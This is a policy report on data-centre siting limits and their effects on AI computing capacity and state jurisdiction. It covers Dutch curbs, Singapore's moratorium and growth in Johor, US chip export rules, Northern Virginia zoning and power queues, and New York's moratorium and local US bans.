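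Companies that rent out data-centre space to many customers have more reason to stay near the capital. Haarlemmermeer, which froze development before Amsterdam did, now has 199 megawatts under construction and 422 in permit applications. A new 400-megawatt substation has eased the local power shortage, though Stratix still sees a tension between permits and available power. In *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?*, van Veen and von Witzleben (2026) counted 26 planned projects across North Holland, needing 1.9 gigawatts in total. Their employer, Leitmotiv, campaigns for tighter control of the industry, and not all permit applications lead to construction, but the count suggests that the limits have not driven developers away.

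It is less clear where Meta put the capacity it had intended for Zeewolde, the only large project in this account that the Netherlands may have lost entirely.

### Cloud services, training and Dutch authority

The Dutch limits have mainly affected cloud services and colocation, in which many companies rent space in one building for their own equipment. Most data centres in and around Amsterdam are colocation sites. Customers choose them because they exchange large amounts of data with other companies nearby and with one of Europe's main internet exchanges. This proximity matters little for training AI models. Meta's campus was for its social networks, and none of the affected projects had a known role in frontier training.

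The projects were also small by frontier standards. Microsoft's three towers will have less than a tenth of the power that the computing hardware alone can draw at New Carlisle, Indiana. A gigawatt campus in the Netherlands would need about 22 hectares even at the density of the Amsterdam towers, so the national rule would confine it to Eemshaven or Middenmeer. It could still be built there if the grid could supply it.

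The Dutch state has the same territorial jurisdiction over a data centre in Groningen as over one in Amsterdam. It would also have had that jurisdiction over the large Meta site planned for Zeewolde, and lost it when the project fell through. The state lost little authority over Meta as an AI developer, however, because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin and the EU AI Act applies in the Netherlands wherever the servers are.

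The state also makes limited use of its authority over the data centres it does host. Customers do not have to tell Dutch authorities what they use a data centre's servers for, and the minister told Kostić and colleagues that the cabinet had no information about Microsoft's plans for the Amsterdam towers. A training run could presumably take place in such a building without the government knowing. Regulators and prosecutors can investigate only if they have some reason to suspect a breach of the law.

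American authorities have jurisdiction over Microsoft because it is an American company, and they can use the CLOUD Act to demand the data it holds there. The minister acknowledged this risk but argued that the Dutch depend on American companies because customers choose them as providers, not because a data centre is in the Netherlands. Refusing to allow the data centre would leave those customers with the same provider. Van Veen and von Witzleben estimate that companies with parents outside the EU will account for 72 per cent of the power demand of the projects planned in North Holland.

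The members of parliament also asked about reports that the Israeli army had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Dutch data centres. The minister replied that Microsoft had switched off the service because it had found that such use would breach its terms.

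## Singapore's moratorium and the growth of data centres in Johor

Singapore is a city-state, so a developer that cannot build there has to go abroad, whereas one that could not build in Amsterdam could try Groningen, under the same national government. Many developers that could not build in Singapore went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. No other case better supports the claim that a refusal in one country pushes data centres into another, although the refusal explains less of Johor's growth than news reports tend to suggest.

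### Why Singapore stopped in 2019

Singapore approved 14 data centres on industrial state land in the five years to early 2021, with 768 megawatts of computing capacity, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years. The Ministry of Trade and Industry gave these figures in *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) to explain why the government had decided to slow the industry down. Data centres used 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020, and officials expected the share to reach 12 per cent by 2030, according to W.Media's *Singapore to Lift Moratorium on Data Centres BUT with Prerequisites*.

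The state owns most of the land in Singapore, so the government could impose the moratorium without a council vote on zoning. It stopped releasing sites for data centres and halted their development on state land it had already released. Officials told the industry in 2019, and Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium* described the halt as "implicitly imposed" at first, behind closed doors. When a member of parliament asked in 2021 whether a moratorium existed, the trade minister confirmed a "temporary pause".

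The moratorium came from Singapore's government rather than from protesters. Ministers were rationing land, not grid connections, in response to the water and power that the industry as a whole consumed.

### Reopening by competition

Singapore's government used the three-year pause to study how the industry could grow sustainably, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024). When the pause ended in 2022, the country had about 70 data centres with a combined capacity of 1,000 megawatts, Savills' *Sustainability is paramount for Singapore's next gen data centres* reported. Since then, most developers have had to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity, in two competitions so far.

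| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2022 | December 2025 |
| Result | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Provisional awards | about 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Size per winner | 10 to 30 MW | 50 MW |
| Highest permitted PUE | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) gives the pilot's limit as 1.3. The second call's limit is 1.25, which means cooling and other overheads can use at most a quarter as much energy as the computing equipment. This is demanding in a tropical climate.

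The second call also required each site to get at least half its power from an approved list of green sources (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Launch of second Data Centre*, 2025). The list includes biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and solar panels on the building's walls. All four winners will build on Jurong Island, where the state's industrial landlord is developing a low-carbon data centre park.

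Construction has been slow. DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, is using its share of the pilot for a 20-megawatt site. News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* gave 2026 as the date for the site's first phase.

In May 2024, Singapore's government said it aimed to add at least 300 megawatts of data centre capacity in the near term, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. It has since awarded 200 megawatts. Officials said in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second Data Centre* (2026) that they would review the need for another call for proposals in 18 to 24 months, so a third call is unlikely before 2028. A separate scheme considers proposals of exceptional strategic value outside these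 calls.

Both calls were partly meant to attract AI computing. But the four new sites together will have only about a fifth of the power that the hardware at New Carlisle can draw, so each is far too small for frontier training.

### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore

Johor had only about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021, according to an often-quoted industry estimate. The property consultancy JLL forecasts that projects planned or under construction will raise the state's capacity to 7,000 megawatts, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report. That is eight times the current level, which implies that Johor now has about 875 megawatts.

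Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have invested in Johor. Other operators include Japan's NTT, the Beijing company ZDATA and Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs. Racks Central has bought land for three campuses of 90 to 175 megawatts each, according to Asia News Network's *Residents in Malaysia's Johor choke on dust, noise*.

Reuters described Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium, to the value of US$35 billion. Some of Johor's growth was certainly spillover from Singapore. Each of Singapore's calls for proposals drew more than 20 bids for four awards, so demand far exceeded what the government would allow. Microsoft won a small allocation in Singapore and also invested in Johor. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) lists links with offshore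 data centres among the strengths of the winning bids.

By a rough calculation, the pause could have displaced 800 to 1,500 megawatts, which is at least close to everything now running in Johor but only 11 to 21 per cent of the planned total. Singapore approved 768 megawatts over five years, or about 150 a year. The pause covered the last part of that period, so the earlier pace may have been as high as 250 a year. At those rates, Singapore would have approved about 1,050 to 1,750 megawatts from 2019 to 2026. Subtracting the 280 megawatts awarded in the two calls gives the estimate.

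This estimate is crude because the AI boom would have raised demand in Singapore too, and some of the missing capacity may have gone to other countries. But Singapore could not have hosted an industry as large as the one Johor is planning. W.Media's figures imply that all of Singapore used an average of about 5,500 megawatts in 2020.

Johor also offered cheaper land and affordable power, which would have attracted developers even without a moratorium. Malaysia's other main centre of expansion is Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres from Singapore. Investment has continued long after the pause ended. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). The pause probably sent the first wave of projects to Johor and helped establish it as a hub, but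 cheap land and demand for AI seem to explain most of what companies have planned since.

### Johor's own limits on water and electricity

State governments control water in Malaysia, and the federal trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has accused them of promising too much of it. He told parliament in October 2026 that states "get excited" about data centres without calculating how much water they have (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

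Johor had already become more selective. In April 2024 it set up a committee of 20 agencies that reviews a project's water and electricity needs before the developer can seek planning permission. In late 2025 it banned the two most water-intensive categories of data centre, which can need up to 50 million litres a day. Developers must now also show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects it to be renewable.

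The state has limited how much water data centres receive. The 19 now running applied for about 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.3 million, or 1.05 per cent of its output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). A state official blamed drought and El Niño for falling levels at six reservoirs, and said the data centres took their water from the Johor River instead.

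The percentage is low partly because most of the planned capacity does not exist yet. If capacity grew eightfold and data centres kept using treated water at the same rate, they would need about 8 per cent of current output. Some operators are using recycled water instead, and ZDATA told Reuters that its site ran entirely on treated wastewater.

Electricity may limit the growth of data centres in Johor more than water does, although water has received more attention. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. On that basis, data centres totalling 7,000 megawatts would use as much electricity as about 3 million households. Johor has roughly 4 million people.

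### Protest in Johor

Malaysia's first public protest against a data centre took place in February 2026, when more than 50 people gathered outside ZDATA's construction site in Gelang Patah. They wanted the dust to stop and compensation for any harm to their health, and they worried about their water supply, according to South China Morning Post's *Malaysia's data centre boom faces backlash*. ZDATA replied that reports had wrongly identified its site as the source of the dust, and that little of its current work there could produce any (*ZDATA Technologies responds to protests of AI datacentre in Johor*).

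Residents near several sites complained that nobody had consulted them. In March, the local state assembly member conceded at a press conference with ZDATA that the government should have consulted residents (Asia News Network, *'Lesson' for Malaysia's Johor*).

The protest came too late to stop the first phase of ZDATA's project, which the company had finished on 4 February. It also cannot have caused the state's ban on water-intensive sites, which was already in place. Public concern has continued. In November 2026 Johor's chief minister was still promising not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026). An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that tighter scrutiny in Malaysia might send investment to other countries in the region, and that inquiries about Thailand were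 already rising.

### Which chips in Johor need an American licence

When a company builds in Johor instead of Singapore, Malaysia gains territorial jurisdiction over the site. Singapore keeps nationality jurisdiction over Singapore-based operators such as DayOne. The move has less effect on American control over chip supply, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats the two countries alike.

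Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H100 and its successors, to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule excludes users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Johor without a licence, as long as the exporter files reports, but a supplier would need a licence to sell the same chips to NTT.

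The rule also restricts the renting of chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could obtain computing power by renting time on someone else's chips. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from using such remote access to get around the controls on shipments.

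An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt. A single hall in one of Johor's larger campuses could exceed the limit. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

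The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might therefore be able to keep running its video feeds on rented chips but need a licence to train a large model on them.

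### Chinese customers and Malaysia's missing records

The scale of Chinese demand is easier to establish than what particular tenants do. Mustaffa reported that the rule put at risk Malaysian projects that depended on AI demand from Chinese companies. Even before the rule was published, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Lenders may have been reacting to general uncertainty, so this does not mean that half the projects had Chinese tenants. None of this evidence shows that anyone has trained a frontier model in Johor.

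US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was working with customs to find out whether chips the two companies had imported had left Malaysia for other countries.

Malaysia's own controls on AI chips, in force since 14 July 2025, apply to chips leaving or passing through the country. Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments* reported that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia needs a permit and must give 30 days' notice. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, describes a narrower duty to give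 notice that applies when the exporter knows or believes that the chips may have a restricted use. The government based the measure on a "catch-all" power over goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

An importer that keeps its chips in Johor and rents them out exports nothing, so these controls give Malaysia little information about it. In November 2026 the Malaysian government said that data centres must comply with the American rules, and that it would notify 117 approved projects once the US government formally communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

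By 1 December, Johari had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). American authorities will soon have more of this information, because exporters must send them monthly reports on the chips they supply without a licence to US-headquartered users.

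## Northern Virginia: zoning disputes and the queue for power

A developer that loses a site in Northern Virginia can move to the next county, or to Texas, and stay under the same federal government. In that respect Northern Virginia is more like Amsterdam than Singapore, but its market is far larger. Blackwell (2026), who runs the data centre practice at the utility Dominion Energy, estimated that Virginia's data centres had a peak demand of 4 gigawatts in 2025. That is more than the next five American markets combined, and roughly four times what Ireland's data centres draw.

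Northern Virginia's data centre cluster began in the late 1990s, when the internet companies UUNET and AOL moved their headquarters to Ashburn, in Loudoun County. AOL laid a large fibre network around its campus, and power was cheap and plentiful, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became 'Data Center Alley'*. Loudoun then lost a third of its tax base in the 2008 housing crash and set out to attract more commercial property. A state tax exemption helped, and the county's economic development director called it "incredibly important" in the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data hub*.

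Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbour, followed from about 2012. Its budget included about $65 million in data centre revenue for 2020 and projects about $550 million for 2027, according to a former chair of the county board in All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). Supervisors who refuse a data centre therefore give up a lot of revenue.

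### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The best-known dispute in the region concerned the Digital Gateway, a plan by the developers QTS and Compass Datacenters for as many as 37 data centres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. The developers obtained three rezonings, of 884, 534 and 342 acres, which allowed about 22 million square feet of buildings. The rezonings total 1,760 acres, though opponents usually give the project's size as about 2,100.

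In November 2022 the county board amended its comprehensive plan, a long-range guide to land use, to accommodate the project. The developers still needed rezonings, because the land was zoned for agriculture. The planning commission and county staff recommended that the board reject them. On 13 December 2023, at the end of a 27-hour meeting, the board approved all three rezonings by four votes to three, with one abstention.

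The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners brought one lawsuit, and a second group of ten landowners brought another, both within the 30 days that state law allows. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, also challenged the approvals, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Opponents objected to large buildings beside a battlefield, new power lines and construction traffic, but the courts based their decision on newspaper advertisements.

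State law required the board to advertise the hearing twice, with at least six days between the notices. A county ordinance required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. The board planned notices in *The Washington Post* for 28 November and 5 December, ahead of a hearing on 12 December. Its clerk missed the newspaper's deadline for confirming the order, and the first notice never ran. The board then placed notices on 2, 5 and 9 December. The first two were three days apart, and the last ran three days before the hearing, so no two notices met both rules. The public also could not read the proposed ordinances until 7 December, after two notices had appeared.

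The board knew about the problem. A lawyer for one group of landowners had written to it the day before the hearing, and one supervisor moved to postpone until the county had given proper notice. The motion failed by five votes to three.

One trial judge blamed the newspaper for the missing notice and dismissed the landowners' case in October 2024, because state law excuses a newspaper's error. The other held a five-day trial, found the county at fault and voided all three rezonings in August 2025. The Virginia Court of Appeals agreed with her on 31 March 2026. Raphael (2026) wrote for the court in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* that residents could enforce the advertising rules even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it.

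The county and Compass dropped their appeals in April, and QTS ended the project on 2 July. The 2022 plan amendment is still in force because the landowners lost a separate challenge to it, but it does not permit construction, so a new developer would have to ask the board for another rezoning. A lawsuit against QTS's development company may also resume. A court had paused it until the appeal ended, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (2026).

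A county can correct an advertising error by publishing new notices and voting again. Prince William did not. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that this was because voters had removed the supervisors who supported the project, and the new board would not have approved it. Her organisation had backed the landowners in court, but her account is consistent with the board's rejection of another campus, Dulles South, by eight votes to none in July 2026, as reported in WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. Dulles South would have had 43 million square feet of data centres, nearly twice as much as the Digital Gateway. The court ruling alone might only have delayed the Digital Gateway, but after the elections the developers had little prospect of a second approval.

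### The end of by-right development

Both projects were outside the district where Prince William allowed data centres by right. The county created that district in 2016 to attract the industry, and as late as October 2024 the board voted to keep it, according to Bristow Beat's *Prince William Supervisors Vote to Keep Data Center Overlay District Intact*. On 22 September 2026 the board voted unanimously to shrink the district and close it to future expansion.

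Prince William County's *DPA2026-00006* (2026) describes five ways for a property to stay in the district. Four depend on the property's status when the board adopted the ordinance, and the fifth covers pending applications that county staff accept for processing by 21 December 2026. Owners who qualify can still build by right. Elsewhere, a new data centre needs a special use permit, even in an office or industrial zone. Lewis, in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*, described the vote as ending by-right approval countywide, but owners who stay in the district keep it.

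Data centre projects outside the district now need a discretionary vote by elected supervisors instead of an administrative review, as the law firm Venable explained in *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026). The supervisors can reject a project even if it meets every zoning rule.

Loudoun County, long a fast track for data centres, made a similar change earlier. By February 2026 it had stepped back from automatic by-right approvals, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026). Developers there now also risk a refusal by the county board, and some have sued after being refused. *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported the latest suits on 4 December.

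### The queue for power

A developer with zoning approval still has to wait for a grid connection. Axios (2024) reported that Dominion had typically taken three to four years to connect large customers, and that in 2024 it added one to three years. The often-quoted seven-year wait comes from these figures. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) reported that this wait applied only to sites above 100 megawatts that Dominion had not yet evaluated, so smaller projects and those already evaluated could expect to connect sooner.

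The queue has since grown. In February 2026 Dominion told the State Corporation Commission, the state's energy regulator, that it had requests for about 70,000 megawatts (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Its record demand from all customers combined was 24,678 megawatts. About 25,000 megawatts of the requests had connection dates, running to the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 had none. Dominion was receiving about ten new requests a month, typically totalling 2,000 to 3,000 megawatts.

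Dominion handles requests above 100 megawatts about ten at a time and limits each project to 300 megawatts, according to News From The States' *New state law mandates review of Dominion's load forecasting* (2026). Each batch can therefore total at most about 3,000 megawatts. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the commission that the queue could take up to 15 years to clear. The undated requests in February would fill at least 15 batches, so that estimate would be about right if Dominion completed one batch a year.

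Dominion defends the process as a way to keep the grid reliable and avoid building lines for projects that never materialise. Google's lawyer complained that Dominion had no strong way to weed out speculative or duplicate requests. If he is right, true demand is smaller than the queue, and serious developers are waiting behind projects that may never be built. The commission has asked Dominion to consider a faster route for some applicants, and a new state law requires a review of how utilities forecast demand.

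The commission has also created a new rate class, GS-5, for customers that need 25 megawatts or more, starting on 1 January 2027. Certain large customers will have to pay for at least 85 per cent of the distribution and transmission capacity in their contracts and 60 per cent of the generation, WYDaily (2025) reported. For example, a data centre that contracted for 100 megawatts and used only 40 would pay for 85 megawatts of network capacity and 60 of generation. The commission wants to protect other customers from the cost of infrastructure for data centres. The minimum charges may also discourage developers from contracting for power they do not need, but they will have less effect on speculative requests that have not yet become contracts.

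### How much time each obstacle added

The Digital Gateway and Dominion's queue give a rough measure of the delay from each source.

| Source of delay | Period measured | Length |
|---|---|---|
| County board | Start of the Digital Gateway plan amendment (July 2021) to rezoning (December 2023) | 29 months |
| Courts | Rezoning to QTS's withdrawal (July 2026) | 31 months, ending in cancellation |
| Power lines | Addition to Dominion's usual connection time for new sites above 100 MW | 1 to 3 years, for a total of up to 7 |

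The 29 months include ordinary planning work, so opposition did not cause all of that delay. Prince William's new permit rule is too recent to have a record of its own. The more serious risk for a developer is a refusal with no end date, as Dulles South shows.

These periods can overlap, because a developer can wait for power while it fights in court. If the Digital Gateway's developers had joined Dominion's queue in August 2024, they could have waited until 2031, long after the litigation ended. They may have secured an earlier place, but the project's size would still have been a problem. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated that it needed 3 to 6 gigawatts and 14 substations. The upper figure exceeds the peak demand of all Virginia's existing data centres, and under Dominion's present limit even 3 gigawatts would take at least ten separate requests. Lifton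 (2026) argues in *Doomed from the start* that the site was a poor choice with unfixable infrastructure problems. Grid constraints would probably have delayed much of the campus even without local opposition, but they do not explain why the developers lost their rezonings.

County boards can also lengthen the queue. On the night Prince William restricted by-right development, its supervisors unanimously rejected a substation that Dominion wanted to build on Vint Hill Road, which homeowners had rallied against. Dominion called such projects essential to a reliable supply for homes and hospitals as well as data centres. Delays like this one look to developers like a shortage of grid capacity, although residents helped to cause them.

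### Where the companies built instead

Some growth has stayed in Virginia. Blackwell (2025) noted in *Data Center Forecasting* that Dominion's customers were expanding within its territory but beyond the traditional Northern Virginia market. Tucker (2026) reported in *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* that the company's contracts for data centre capacity in the state rose by 5.3 gigawatts in the first part of 2026, to 53.8 gigawatts. That is more than 13 times the data centres' current peak demand, so much of it may arrive late or never, but developers have not abandoned Virginia.

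Other investment is moving inland to Texas and the Midwest. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, attributes this to both the availability of power and local opposition, but nobody has published figures that separate the two. Speed is also an attraction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that American AI data centres take about 24 months on average from approval to running chips, largely in places with favourable rules such as Texas. It is not known whether or where QTS and Compass will build the capacity they had planned for the Digital Gateway.

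### Frontier training and state authority

Frontier training probably uses only a small share of Northern Virginia's data-centre capacity, though there is no published figure. Virginia's 451 data centres used 3,583 megawatts in 2024, an average of about 8 megawatts each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider even a 100-megawatt site too small for frontier training today, and their examples of leading AI sites are in Indiana and Texas. A few Virginia campuses may be much larger than average, and a company could link neighbouring buildings for a single training run. Still, Dominion's 300-megawatt limit makes it hard to assemble a gigawatt site in the state quickly.

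The Digital Gateway, which residents stopped, would have been large enough for frontier training. At 3 gigawatts or more, it would have exceeded even New Carlisle's present capacity. But there is no evidence that it would have hosted such training. Its planning began in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, in a region that specialises in cloud services, and neither developer trains frontier models.

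If a training site goes to Texas instead, Virginia loses the power to tax it or set conditions on it. Virginia could set such conditions through its data centre tax exemption, which costs the state nearly $2 billion a year. In 2026 Senate Democrats wanted to end or phase out the exemption, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats proposed tying it to environmental standards or studying it further. Legislators could also make the exemption conditional on providing information about large training runs, but this would only affect companies that want the exemption enough to build in Virginia.

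## New York's statewide moratorium and the spread of local bans in the United States

On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62, which paused state permits for all large data centres, whereas Virginia's counties had refused them one at a time. New York was the first state to impose such a moratorium, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hundreds of cities and counties have imposed their own moratoriums, and voters approved more in November.

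### What New York's order stops

The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues the state's environmental permits, to set aside any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data centre that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Discretionary permits require officials to exercise judgement. Developers can still obtain routine registrations and general permits, and the pause does not apply to applications that the department had judged complete before 14 July.

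A developer cannot avoid the limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining land as one data centre. Davis Polk advised clients to consider redesigning their projects to stay below 50 megawatts. A site that small might suit ordinary cloud computing but not frontier training.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. An AI company might argue that training a model is research, although the examples given are quantum computing, biomedical research and academic facilities, including the state-backed Empire AI consortium.

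The moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service completes a study of the whole industry's effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The department must hold a public hearing and take comments first. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out.

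The order does not cover local permits, so a town can still approve a data centre, but the developer may then be unable to get the state permits it needs. In Northern Virginia, by contrast, county boards refused projects that the state was subsidising through its tax exemption.

Hochul's order was a political decision, not a connection limit, though grid pressure was one of her reasons. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests in the state's connection queue in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 gigawatts of that arrived in 2025. The total is about a sixth of what Dominion faces in Virginia. The order leaves the queue in place but directs officials to consider making data centres pay in advance for grid upgrades and support new clean power.

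Neither law firm names a project that the order stopped, so it is unclear whether the queue included any frontier training site. If a developer moved such a site to another state, New York would lose its authority over the site's permits, but its law on frontier models could still apply to models offered in New York, wherever they were trained.

### The legislature's bill and Maine's failed ban

Nearly six weeks before the order, New York's legislature had passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The Senate approved it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, which was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

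| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the moratorium applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Projects spared | Those with complete permit applications before 14 July | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
| Help for host communities | A framework that towns may use in negotiations | Compulsory funding from certain large data centres |

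The bill would also set renewable energy and labour standards for sites of 5 megawatts or more, and create new electricity and water rates for large data centres. Its moratorium would cover a 30-megawatt data centre, which the order does not. But the order is harsher for some developers because it lacks the bill's exemption for companies that had started building without all their state permits. The order could also last longer than a year, although a governor can withdraw an executive order without asking the legislature.

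For frontier compute, the choice between 20 and 50 megawatts makes no difference, since any new frontier site would exceed both limits.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Oklahoma's failed. A statewide ban in Maine also failed earlier in 2026, though it came within one House vote of success, according to the same report. Opponents of data centres there have done better locally, and in November Maine voters approved three six-month local moratoriums and one partial ban.

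Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that, as of August, governors and lawmakers in other states were still hesitating to follow New York, while cities and counties acted. But in Texas, which has attracted developers with its speed, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects and a statewide halt to grid connections, according to Data Center Watch (2026) in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. The halt is a connection limit, even though a politician imposed it, and it could matter more for frontier training than New York's order because Texas already hosts some of the leading AI sites.

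### Local bans and moratoriums

Local governments have adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023. Most are pauses that give officials time to write rules, and the total doesn't reflect how much they vary in length. Marshalltown, Iowa, stopped taking applications for four months, whereas Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Memphis settled on 135 days after an 18-month proposal failed in a tied vote.

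Councils can also extend existing moratoriums. In November the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until 30 June 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Many places restrict data centres before any developer has applied to build one. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November although it had no applications for them. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, a neighbouring city in Minnesota. Superior could not stop that project, but it could prevent a similar one within its own limits.

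A moratorium of this kind removes a possible site without cancelling any planned capacity. Its effect depends on whether developers would have wanted to build there and whether a neighbouring county would still accept them. The growing number of moratoriums is therefore better evidence of public hostility than of lost computing power. Moratoriums also raise costs, since a company may have to follow and lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules.

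### The November 2026 ballot measures

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. All six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

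The total combines 27 voter-approved measures that restricted or opposed data centres with 13 defeated measures that would have helped or endorsed them. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and Maine's three moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, developments that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day will need voters' approval. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a vote if a proposed data centre on a former industrial site costs more than $450 million.

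Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Another four came from the town of Wilmington, Ohio, where voters refused to rezone separate pieces of residential land. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Places where a data centre is already controversial are more likely to hold a vote, so 46 out of 47 does not mean that 98 per cent of American towns would refuse one.

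Still, developers have lost almost every contest, in states as different as Kansas and California, which suggests that they would struggle to win a local referendum. They would do better where a council decides, or where by-right development makes a vote unnecessary.

The effect on elections for public office is less clear. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central theme of his successful Senate campaign in Ohio, calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But by September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that the issue consistently decided elections.

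### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most news coverage of opposition to data centres across the US relies on the tracker Data Center Watch. For the first quarter of 2026, it counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Its second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

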